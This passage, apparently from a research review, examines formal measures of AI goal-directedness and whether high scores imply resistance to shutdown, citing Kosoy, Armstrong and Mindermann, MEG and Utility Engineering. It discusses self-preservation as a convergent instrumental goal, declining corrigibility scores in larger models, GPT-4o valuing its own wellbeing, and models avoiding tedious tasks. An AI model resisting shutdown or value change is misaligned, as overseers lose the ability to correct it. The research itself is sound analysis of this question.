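The revised measure uses plain description length, because Kosoy had realised that computation costs weren't necessary. The bound on K(π) assumes that the optimal policy is computable. Kosoy's default prior without computation costs is the Solomonoff prior, which combines all computable environments but can't be computed exactly. AIXI, the theoretical agent that is optimal for this prior, has an infinite score, since no computable policy does as well. A computable policy's score is at most about K(π), and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests reading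 it as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. Changing the programming language changes the score by at most a constant, which isn't true of the measure of intelligence that Leike and Hutter criticised.

A reader of the 2023 article doubted that the unbounded version would always recognise strong agents. A short program can approximate AIXI by searching for a fixed number of steps, since a few symbols are enough to specify an enormous number. Such a program might pursue its goal extremely well, but its short length would limit its score. Kosoy was aware of this and regards the unbounded version as a toy model. A realistic version would have to count computation.

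### The wrapper objection

A commenter on Kosoy's original proposal objected that the construction from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* can turn any policy into a reward function that the policy maximises. This reward function is only slightly more complex than the policy itself, so any policy can pass as a maximiser.

Kosoy replied that this complexity is very large by the standard of the measure. The wrapped reward function contains the policy, so C(U) is about the same as C(π) and the margin is about zero. For a high score, the utility function must be much simpler than the policy. The commenter answered that any way of compressing the reward function would also compress the policy inside it, so the policy could never be much more complex than the reward function. Kosoy agreed that this is true of the wrapped function, but other functions don't contain the policy. The agent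 gets a high score if one of those gives a large margin. Otherwise it counts as unintelligent under the measure, even though the wrapped function fits it perfectly.

With the same invented numbers, and assuming that the cauldron robot's own policy has a complexity of 500 bits, three utility functions compare as follows:

| Utility function | Complexity of the function | Least complex policy that does as well | Margin |
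| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One point for each full minute | 30 | 500 | 470 |
| Full marks only for following the robot's policy | 510 | 500 | −10 |
| The same value for every history | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The robot's score is the largest margin that any function gives, so it is at least 470. The constant function is always the shortest fit, but it gives no margin here because the simplest possible policy does as well on it as the robot does.

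### The policy "always choose A"

An essay on the complexity of goal-directed behaviour proposes, more simply, that goal-directed policies have short descriptions relative to the size of their environment. For example, the instruction "find the exit" stays the same length as a maze grows, while an arbitrary list of what to do at each point gets longer. The same instruction produces a different route in each maze.

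But the policy "always choose action A" has an extremely short description and isn't goal-directed, as a reviewer of the essay pointed out. The author agreed, because such an agent does nothing to make sure it can still choose A if something goes wrong. The author suggested that the agent's supposed goal is too local, since it concerns only the agent's own output.

Kosoy's measure correctly gives this policy a score of about zero, without a separate rule about locality. The whole policy takes only a few bits to describe, so no utility function can be much simpler than it.

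Suppose action A is ringing a bell. An agent that always rings will keep trying to ring while someone carries the bell away. An agent that hides the bell from thieves and repairs it when it cracks needs a much longer policy, but its goal is still short: to ring the bell as often as possible. It can therefore score highly. In this example, a high score does go with self-protection, because protecting the bell is the difficult part of the task.

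### Adding a clause about deference

A high score doesn't always require resistance. Suppose a light shows at the start of each run whether someone wants the cauldron robot to stay off. The robot can't affect the light, and the light carries no information about how hard the cauldron will be to fill. The original robot, with its score of 470, ignores the light. A deferential robot stays off when the light is on and otherwise acts exactly like the original.

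The deferential robot's utility function can be the original one with an added clause. Under this clause, when the light is on, the robot gets one point for staying switched off and nothing for anything else. Let the clause have a complexity of d bits.

No policy can beat the deferential robot in runs where the light is on, because it already gets the full point. A policy that does as well overall must therefore fill cauldrons at least as well as the robot does when the light is off. Anyone could convert such a policy into an equally good one for the original job by adding a short instruction, of e bits, to behave as if the light were always off. Since the original job needs 500 bits, the policy must have at least 500 − e. The utility function now has 30 + d bits, so

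score of the deferential robot ≥ 500 − e − (30 + d) = 470 − d − e.

If the clause takes 20 bits and the instruction 10, the deferential robot scores at least 440. Under a simplicity prior, a 20-bit clause made compliance a million times less likely before any testing, but here it lowers the score by 20 points out of 470. The measure excludes contrived goals but not deferential ones, so a high score doesn't imply that an agent will resist shutdown. A clause that rewards holding still while someone installs a new goal would have much the same effect.

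The clause might be longer in practice, because it would also have to discourage the robot from blocking requests or talking people out of them. Kosoy suspects that corrigibility isn't an especially natural concept, which would make it hard to formalise and build, though some weak versions might be feasible. But even a long clause lowers the score only by about its own length, and scores have no upper limit. If an agent's ordinary work supports a score of 400,000, a clause of 10,000 bits lowers it by 2.5%.

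A robot that defends itself cleverly could score higher than either of these robots, as the bell-ringer does, because clever defence takes skill. But these scores can't predict how an agent will respond when someone asks it to stop, because calculating them requires the agent's whole policy, which includes that response.

### Goals and mistakes

An observer could also describe the deferential robot as wanting only full cauldrons and making a mistake whenever the light comes on. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) study this ambiguity in people in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They consider inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Occam's razor is the rule of preferring simpler explanations.

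A person's policy π can be split into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and errors. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π. Any reward function fits any policy π when paired with the planner that outputs π whatever the reward is. So even knowing what someone would do in every situation doesn't rule out any reward function they might have.

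A preference for simple pairs doesn't solve the problem, because three degenerate pairs are always among the simplest:

| Reward function | Planner | Description of the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 for everything | outputs π whatever the reward is | wants nothing and acts from habit |
| 1 for each action that π recommends, otherwise 0 | takes the action with the highest immediate reward | wants only to do what they do, and succeeds |
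| −1 for each action that π recommends, otherwise 0 | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | wants to do anything else, and always fails |

No pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of π, because the pair can generate π. The degenerate pairs aren't much longer than that description, since each consists of π and a few extra instructions. This holds in any programming language that can express the extra instructions briefly.

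A similar argument applies to a sensible pair, in which the planner skilfully maximises the person's real reward R. A planner that minimises −R behaves in exactly the same way. This reversed pair is only slightly longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's real goal from its opposite.

Counting computation time doesn't help either. A planner that ignores its input takes no longer to run than the policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that versions of the other two degenerate pairs can be almost as fast. This is a problem for anyone who looks for the pair with the lowest total complexity, even with a measure like Kosoy's.

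They also argue, without proof, that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible pair specifies which choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of their preferences has to separate this effect from how much they like chocolate. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

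A critic on LessWrong found this part unconvincing. The true account of someone's goals and biases may be very complex, but so is the policy, and the account might still be the shortest way to generate it. The critic also thought the same argument would wrongly rule out preferring simple laws in physics. One could describe the history of the universe using empty initial conditions and the law "then everything that happened happens", yet physicists still prefer simple laws. Armstrong replied that the argument about the degenerate pairs has much stronger formal support than the argument about the sensible one. Two bits of extra information would exclude the three standard examples, but others almost as bad would replace them. The reversed pair alone also shows that simplicity can't settle the matter.

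Another commenter pointed out that predicting behaviour doesn't require separating goals from planning. The separation matters for working out what a person would do if they made fewer mistakes, or for helping them get what they want.

Information about how an agent makes decisions can help identify its goal when its behaviour fits more than one. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only four tens can beat. She calls. She may want the money and have calculated that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he does. These goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If we could see that Alice's algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above 50%, we would conclude that she wants the money.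 That conclusion would still assume that the part of the algorithm labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning.

In discussing his paper, Armstrong said that the division into planner and reward is a way of treating something as an agent, like Dennett's intentional stance, and not a natural fact about the world. Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that whether a system is an agent and what its goal is both depend on the observer's frame of reference.

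### Whether Kosoy's measure avoids the ambiguity

Kosoy's measure rules out all three degenerate pairs. If the reward is always 0, every policy, including the simplest, does as well as the agent's own. A reward for following π is as complex as π. If the agent loses a point for every action, it does as badly as possible, so every other policy does at least as well. The same reasoning rules out a skilled agent's goal with its sign reversed.

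The measure can do this because it assumes that an agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a *normative assumption*, an assumption about rewards or planners that can't be inferred from observation alone. It is reasonable for a capable agent, but it doesn't settle every case, and the deferential robot is a difficult one.

Suppose the robot's light comes on in 10% of runs. The original function counts only full minutes, so the robot scores nothing in those runs. A cruder robot that works in every run but fills 10% fewer minutes scores as well on that function. If the cruder policy needs only 300 bits, the original function gives a margin of 270. The function with the deference clause gives a margin of at least 440, so the measure attributes deference to the robot.

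Now suppose the light comes on once in a million runs. A rival policy must be almost as skilled as the robot to score as well on the original function, and might need 495 bits. The original function's margin would then be 465. If the function with the clause has a margin of exactly 440, the goal without deference scores higher, even though the robot stays off every time someone asks. Each acceptance then counts as a rare lapse. An engineer who trusted this result and improved the robot's planning to serve its supposed goal would remove the lapses, and the robot would no longer comply.

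The difficulty disappears for a perfect agent. If the deferential robot is so good that no computable policy matches it on the function with the clause, that function gives an infinite margin. The original function gives only a finite margin, because the robot loses some utility by complying, and a computable policy can get close enough to perfect to match it. Real agents fall somewhere in between.

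Kosoy's conjecture is about this limit, and opposes Armstrong's conclusion that observers can't deduce preferences from behaviour alone. The informal version is that intelligent agents have well-defined beliefs and goals. Suppose a policy scores at least g with each of two pairs of utility function and prior. If g is high enough, the best policy for one pair should also be close to the best for the other.

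A commenter objected that this wouldn't let anyone infer the utility function, since two different functions can have the same optimal policy. Kosoy answered that the aim is to produce behaviour that serves the function, possibly better than the observed agent does, and not necessarily to identify it. Kosoy added that the formal statement of the conjecture was probably false, though another version might work.

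*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes a narrower conjecture about perfect agents. If AIXI would follow the same policy for two computable utility functions, those functions should agree on any small enough region of histories, apart from a change of scale. A reader asked whether one could alter a function somewhere the optimal policy never goes, and Kosoy agreed that this makes the conjecture false as stated. For example, setting the utility to 0 after an action that the agent never takes leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

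A corrected version of the conjecture would help people who want to learn an agent's goals, but it wouldn't imply resistance to modification. If a near-perfect agent always accepted shutdown, the conjecture would suggest that it has a fairly definite goal, and that goal would have to make accepting shutdown worthwhile.

### Intelligence as the pursuit of instrumental goals

In 2025 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor suggested, as a rough definition, that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, which are goals useful for almost any purpose, such as obtaining energy. Taylor objects that the measure Leike and Hutter criticised judges every agent by how much observable reward it gets, which may not be its goal. A paperclip maximiser isn't stupid because it produces hardly any staples. If it is capable, it would be good at achieving convergent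 instrumental goals, as would a capable staple maximiser.

This avoids having to work out what an agent ultimately wants. An observer can first measure how effective an agent is, and then look for other differences between equally effective agents, such as whether they end up making paperclips or staples. Taylor accepts that some goals, such as dying as fast as possible, would make an agent unintelligent by this definition. A useless habit, such as digging a ditch and filling it in again, would also lower an agent's intelligence.

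One commenter argued that the proposal works better as a measure or a theorem than as a definition, because resources and survival matter in games with many turns, but an agent can be intelligent in a game with only one. Taylor replied that the important cases, such as inventing new technology, take many turns. Taylor also wanted a measure that wouldn't rate a system as unintelligent just because it deliberately gave wrong answers.

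Survival and keeping one's goals are convergent instrumental goals, so by this definition an agent that preserves itself is, other things being equal, more intelligent than one that lets people switch it off. The deferential robot would score lower for every run in which it stays off, however well it fills cauldrons in the others. Because the definition includes the words "tends to", it allows exceptions, such as an agent that is excellent at gathering knowledge and energy but stops on the rare occasions when someone asks.

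Taylor's definition may be useful for describing dangerous systems, but it can't support the claim that capable systems will be dangerous. An AI system that proves difficult theorems is intelligent in the ordinary sense. To conclude that it will protect itself, we would need evidence that it is also intelligent in Taylor's sense, and part of that evidence would be how it responds when someone tries to switch it off.

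## Algorithms and experiments that fit goals to observed behaviour

Kosoy's measure requires an agent's whole policy, which nobody has for a trained AI system. In practice, researchers observe only part of a system's behaviour, choose a class of utility functions, and check how well the best function in the class predicts that behaviour. The class has to be narrow enough to exclude trivial fits like Shah's.

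### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of explaining a system: as a *device*, which maps inputs directly to outputs, or as an *agent*, which chooses whatever best serves a goal. Every system fits both descriptions. A thermostat can be described as following the rule "heat when the room is too cold" or as pursuing the goal of keeping the room near a set temperature, and the two descriptions are about equally simple. The network that proposed moves for the Go program AlphaGo can be described as a map from positions to moves, but listing its weights takes far more space than stating the goal of winning at Go. Orseau and colleagues start with even odds on the two explanations and use Bayes' rule to work out which makes the observed behaviour more probable.

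The test system is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent explanation allows four goals, one for each balloon, and an unknown error rate. The device explanation allows any rule that picks the next move based on the triangle's last move and the type of cell in front of it. About 10¹⁴ such rules are deterministic, and the device explanation also covers noisy ones.

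The agent explanation can accommodate mistakes. Suppose that exactly one of the four moves is best for a given goal at each step, and that every error rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Ten best moves in a row then have a probability of 1/11, and nine best moves with one particular mistake have a probability of 1/330. A system that moved at random would produce either sequence about once in a million tries. One mistake makes the sequence 30 times less probable under that goal, but the goal still explains it far better than chance.

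| What the triangle does | Favoured explanation | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | device | about 300 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | agent | about 900 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | agent | about 100,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | device | about 12 to 1 |

In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. If an agent must keep a single goal, the odds favour the device explanation by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues allow the goal to change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), the odds favour the agent explanation by about 700 trillion to one.

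An agent that let someone change its goal would leave a trajectory like this. None of the four balloon goals fits the whole trajectory, so the change remains visible, unlike in Shah's construction. However, the experiment didn't test resistance to modification. The experimenters could steer the triangle, and nobody tried to change its goal. Each fit was partial, since it covered a single trajectory.

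The method is harder to apply to wider classes. If the devices include all computer programs, weighted by simplicity, a general planning program turns any agent into a device, the same problem that plain description length had in Kosoy's definition. The odds in favour of agency can then never exceed a fixed bound. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computation time. But their agents are not penalised for time spent planning, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues propose doubling the penalty on the length of the goal.

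### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use a model in which agents make costly mistakes less often than harmless ones. For a utility function U, they consider every level of expected utility that some policy can reach. For each level, they find the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible in every other way. The result is a family of predictions that ranges from very incompetent pursuit of U to perfect pursuit. The maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a policy π is

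MEG = max E[Σ (ln p(d) − ln(1/n))],

where p(d) is the probability that a member of the family gives to the agent's decision d, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over the agent's decisions, the expectation is over what happens when the agent follows π, and the maximum is over the family. The score is therefore how much better U predicts the agent than random guessing does.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Let U be 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Each member of the family goes towards the cheese with some probability q, and the best prediction is q = 0.8. Its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice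 between two options.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because q = 0 predicts it perfectly. The measure therefore can't tell a goal from its opposite, which leaves part of the planner-reward problem unsolved, though MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such policies a negative score. A constant utility function always scores 0, because every policy gets the same utility under it and so the family contains only random guessing.

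### Restricting what utility may depend on

MEG doesn't penalise complicated utility functions, so MacDermott and colleagues avoid trivial fits by choosing *target variables* and allowing only utility functions of those variables. Suppose a second mouse always goes left, wherever the cheese is. The mouse scores 0 if the target variable is whether it gets the cheese, because it succeeds exactly half the time. It scores 0.69 if the target is its own movement, because a utility function that rewards going left predicts its behaviour perfectly. With a rich enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score when the target is its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

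A measure of goal-directedness that leaves actions out of its target variables can still count compliance as goal-directed if the targets include the shutdown request. Suppose the cauldron robot's shutdown light is on in half of all runs, and the robot fills the cauldron when the light is off and leaves it empty when the light is on. With the water level as the only target, the robot scores 0, like the mouse that always goes left, and an observer would wrongly conclude that it has no goal. If the targets are the water level and the light, a utility function that rewards "full with the light off" and "empty with the light on" gives the robot the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about systems that take instructions, whose goal-directedness shows up fully only if the targets include the instruction.

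Their experiments use a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top edge and wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. The agent gets 10 points in a goal square, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 elsewhere. They calculated MEG for the real reward and for the best function they could find in a class of small neural networks that score squares. When they made an optimal policy act increasingly at random, both scores fell towards zero, as they should. In a second experiment, they enlarged the goal region and measured the optimal policy each time:

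| Length of the goal region | MEG for the real reward | MEG for the fitted function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Reaching a large goal region is weaker evidence of a goal because it is easier to do by accident, although the score for the real reward rises slightly at four squares. The fitted score stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy better than the real reward does. In the first row the fitted score is lower than the real one, presumably because the algorithm, which guarantees only a lower bound, missed the best function.

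The better prediction could mislead an observer. If someone blocked the nearest goal squares, the real reward would give the agent a reason to go to the others, but the fitted function would not.

A critic objected that a policy gets the maximum score only if it is the *unique* best policy. Suppose two routes to the cheese are equally short and the mouse always takes the first. The most random of the best policies takes each route half the time, so the mouse's choice of route adds nothing to the score, even though it always gets the cheese as fast as possible. A defender of the measure replied that following one of many optimal policies is weaker evidence of a goal, because it is more likely to happen by accident. This seems right for routes to cheese. But the measure treats compliance the same way: if a utility function assigns equal utility to complying with a request and refusing it, the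 agent's reliable compliance adds nothing to the score for that function.

The same critic pointed out that a rock may happen to be the right size to seal a bottle, and that changing the size of the hole would show whether the fit is accidental. MEG doesn't require such a test. It weights situations by how often the agent meets them, so a response to a very rare shutdown request would hardly affect the score. For this reason, MEG isn't a full fit in the strict sense, even though MacDermott and colleagues had complete policies to work with. They didn't test resistance to modification, and they left studying interventions to future work.

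### Policies that suit many rewards

Instead of looking for the best-fitting goal, Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask whether a policy is close to optimal for many different reward functions. They generate policies in three ways:

- They pick a policy at random.
- They give every transition between states a random reward and find a policy that is optimal for it.
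- They do the same with a *sparse* reward, which is close to zero for most transitions.

They use sparsity in place of a simplicity prior, because a sparse reward takes fewer numbers to specify. A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio of its probabilities under two of these methods. They estimate the ratio by training a classifier on equal numbers of policies from each. If the classifier assigns a 90% probability to a policy having come from a random reward rather than a random choice of policy, the score is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

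The first test used 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions, in which the agent could always stay where it was. The classifiers learned to distinguish optimal policies from random ones. Policies with high scores tended to stay in place less often and to pass through states with more exits. But the classifiers could not adequately distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for ordinary ones, so the simplicity criterion did not work in this setting.

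Xu and Rivera had more success with sparse rewards in a simulated taxi game, but tests of what the classifier had learned were inconclusive. In one test, they changed 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and the scores hardly changed. They also trained copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B with feedback on one token of each text, on ten tokens or on all of them. A classifier using the models' internal activity correctly ranked the three kinds by how sparse their feedback was, even on a new set of maths problems. This shows that sparse feedback leaves a detectable trace in a model, but it doesn't show that the model has a simpler goal.

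In the small environments, the fit was full because the classifier could use the whole policy. Xu and Rivera assumed resistance to modification without measuring it. In a speculative section, they write that a strong optimiser with the wrong goal would want to protect itself from modification. Their measure also makes an agent that accepts shutdown look less goal-directed, because the agent enters a state and stays there, which lowers its score. A low score for such an agent would only repeat Turner's result that most random rewards over states favour keeping options open.

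Later work applies measures of goal-directedness to language models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) assigns the model a goal instead of fitting one to its behaviour. It compares how well a model does on a task with how well it could do if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means the model does no better than chance. In tasks about building towers from blocks, a model that is bad at measuring blocks can score 1 without building the best tower. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) judges behaviour by what the agent believes about its environment, so a sensible action based on a false belief can still count as pursuing the goal. Neither measure tests whether an agent would defend its goal.

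Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The earlier experiments partly support this. The triangle that changed balloons counted as a device or an agent depending on whether the observer allowed goals to change, and the compliant robot's score depends on whether the observer includes the light.

### Utilities fitted to language models' stated choices

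Language models make it possible to ask for preferences directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The outcomes included receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked each question several times and in both orders, then fitted a model in which the utility of outcome x is a random number with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

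P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is ½, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The criterion is accuracy on pairs left out of the fitting, with no preference for simple functions.

Unlike Shah's, this fit could have failed, because a list of 500 outcomes has 124,750 pairs and the fitted utilities have only 1,000 adjustable numbers. In Dreier's example, a circular preference disappears when the outcomes are described more finely. That can't happen here, because the same outcome appears in many pairs and the researchers decide what counts as the same outcome.

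The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, and the utility of a gamble came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. These results partly support premise 1, that capable systems come close to satisfying the axioms. They cover preferences over short descriptions, stated in answer to a questionnaire, and not a policy.

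The utilities gave mixed evidence about self-preservation and power. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, but more capable models were generally more opposed to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power.

### Attitudes to a change of values

Mazeika and colleagues separately measured how models regard changes to their own values. For each pair of outcomes, they wrote a new outcome in which the model's future preference between the two is reversed. The severity of a reversal is the difference between the model's present utilities for the original two outcomes. They also fitted utilities to the reversals, and defined a *corrigibility score* as the correlation between a reversal's severity and its utility. A low score means the model likes more severe reversals less. Scores fell as models got larger.

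This measures stated attitudes, and Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values. The score also leaves out a model's overall aversion to change. Suppose three reversals have severities of 1, 2 and 3 and utilities of −1, −2 and −3. The correlation between severity and utility is −1, the lowest possible. It would still be −1 if the utilities were 9, 8 and 7 and every other outcome had a utility below 5, although that model would choose any of these reversals over every other outcome.

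The reversals also describe a change that has already happened, and they include no request from anyone entitled to make one. Like Thorstad's dog, a model might still give up what it prefers when told to. The result is therefore some evidence for premise 3 if the premise is about what a model prefers, but not if it is about what a model would do.

Mazeika and colleagues also changed a model's values by training Llama-3.1-8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This experiment didn't test resistance either, because the model had no opportunity to resist.

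### What forced choices leave out

When a model answers with a single token, it gives each possible answer a number and converts the numbers into probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that this is the same as a standard economic model of choice, with the numbers as utilities. If "A" has 2 and "B" has 1, the model chooses A with probability e²/(e² + e) = 73%. A utility function therefore always fits the answers to a single question, much as in Shah's construction. The fit is informative only if an option keeps its utility when the question changes. In experiments on investment choices, the models were coherent about economic content, and their main failures came from features of the question that should have been irrelevant.

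The order of the options can affect a model's choice. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked option "A" whichever one that was, but it always chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "always pick A" is how the model expresses indifference. Averaging over both orders turns this into an even split, and they found that it made utilities fit the choices much better.

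But an even split could also reflect a preferential gap, the kind Thornley's shutdown proposal relies on. Adding a few dollars to the $3,000 would help distinguish a gap from indifference, but a method that records both as indifference can't detect gaps. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer "Equal" or "Depends" in moral dilemmas and reports how often they do so, but excludes those answers when ranking the models' values.

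Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the fitted preferences extend to slightly different outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of the outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues, wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A series passed if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one:

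| Model | Series that passed without reasoning | Series that passed with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Coherence rose when the models could reason before answering, but it did not rise steadily with model size. The test is strict, since one small dip fails a whole series, and seven different rates in random order have only a 1 in 5,040 chance of passing. So the models' preferences have real structure, but less than the rarity of cycles suggested. Ajayi and colleagues did not test whether the models resist modification, and they left out the outcome categories on self-preservation and power-seeking.

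Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, replaced hypothetical outcomes with tasks that the model had to start after choosing them. Across 20 models, the more capable ones again had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, after a correction for large biases towards options in one position. The models avoided long, tedious tasks and questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. They preferred questions that called for the sort of text they produced when free to write anything.

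These preferences concern what the model does, not how the world turns out afterwards. The results therefore suggest that models can become more coherent as they become more capable without shifting towards caring only about outcomes. The argument for resistance depends on that shift. The fits were again partial, and Wang and colleagues did not ask models to accept or refuse a modification.

The most serious problem for the fitted utilities is that they may not motivate anything. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting procedure on seven models, with outcomes such as policies and lives saved in particular countries. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held out from the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models writing tasks, including essays and translations, and told them a sponsor would bring about a particular outcome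 if their work was judged the best. If the utilities were motives, the models should have worked harder for outcomes they ranked highly.

The models didn't do detectably better work when promised a high-ranked outcome. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work done for a high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. The models had room to improve, because telling them how important it was to do well produced the preferred text 76.8% of the time. Plainly harmful outcomes could make a difference, since work done for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause.

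Zhou and Ackerman didn't test how models respond to modification, but their result weakens any inference from the corrigibility score to behaviour. If a model's ranking of policies and lives saved has no effect on how well it writes an essay, its dislike of a change to its values may have no effect on whether it accepts one. Some systems clearly pursue results, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. To test whether the goal fitted to such a system also predicts resistance, researchers would have to fit the goal before anyone asks the system to stop, then ask it to stop and see whether it resists.
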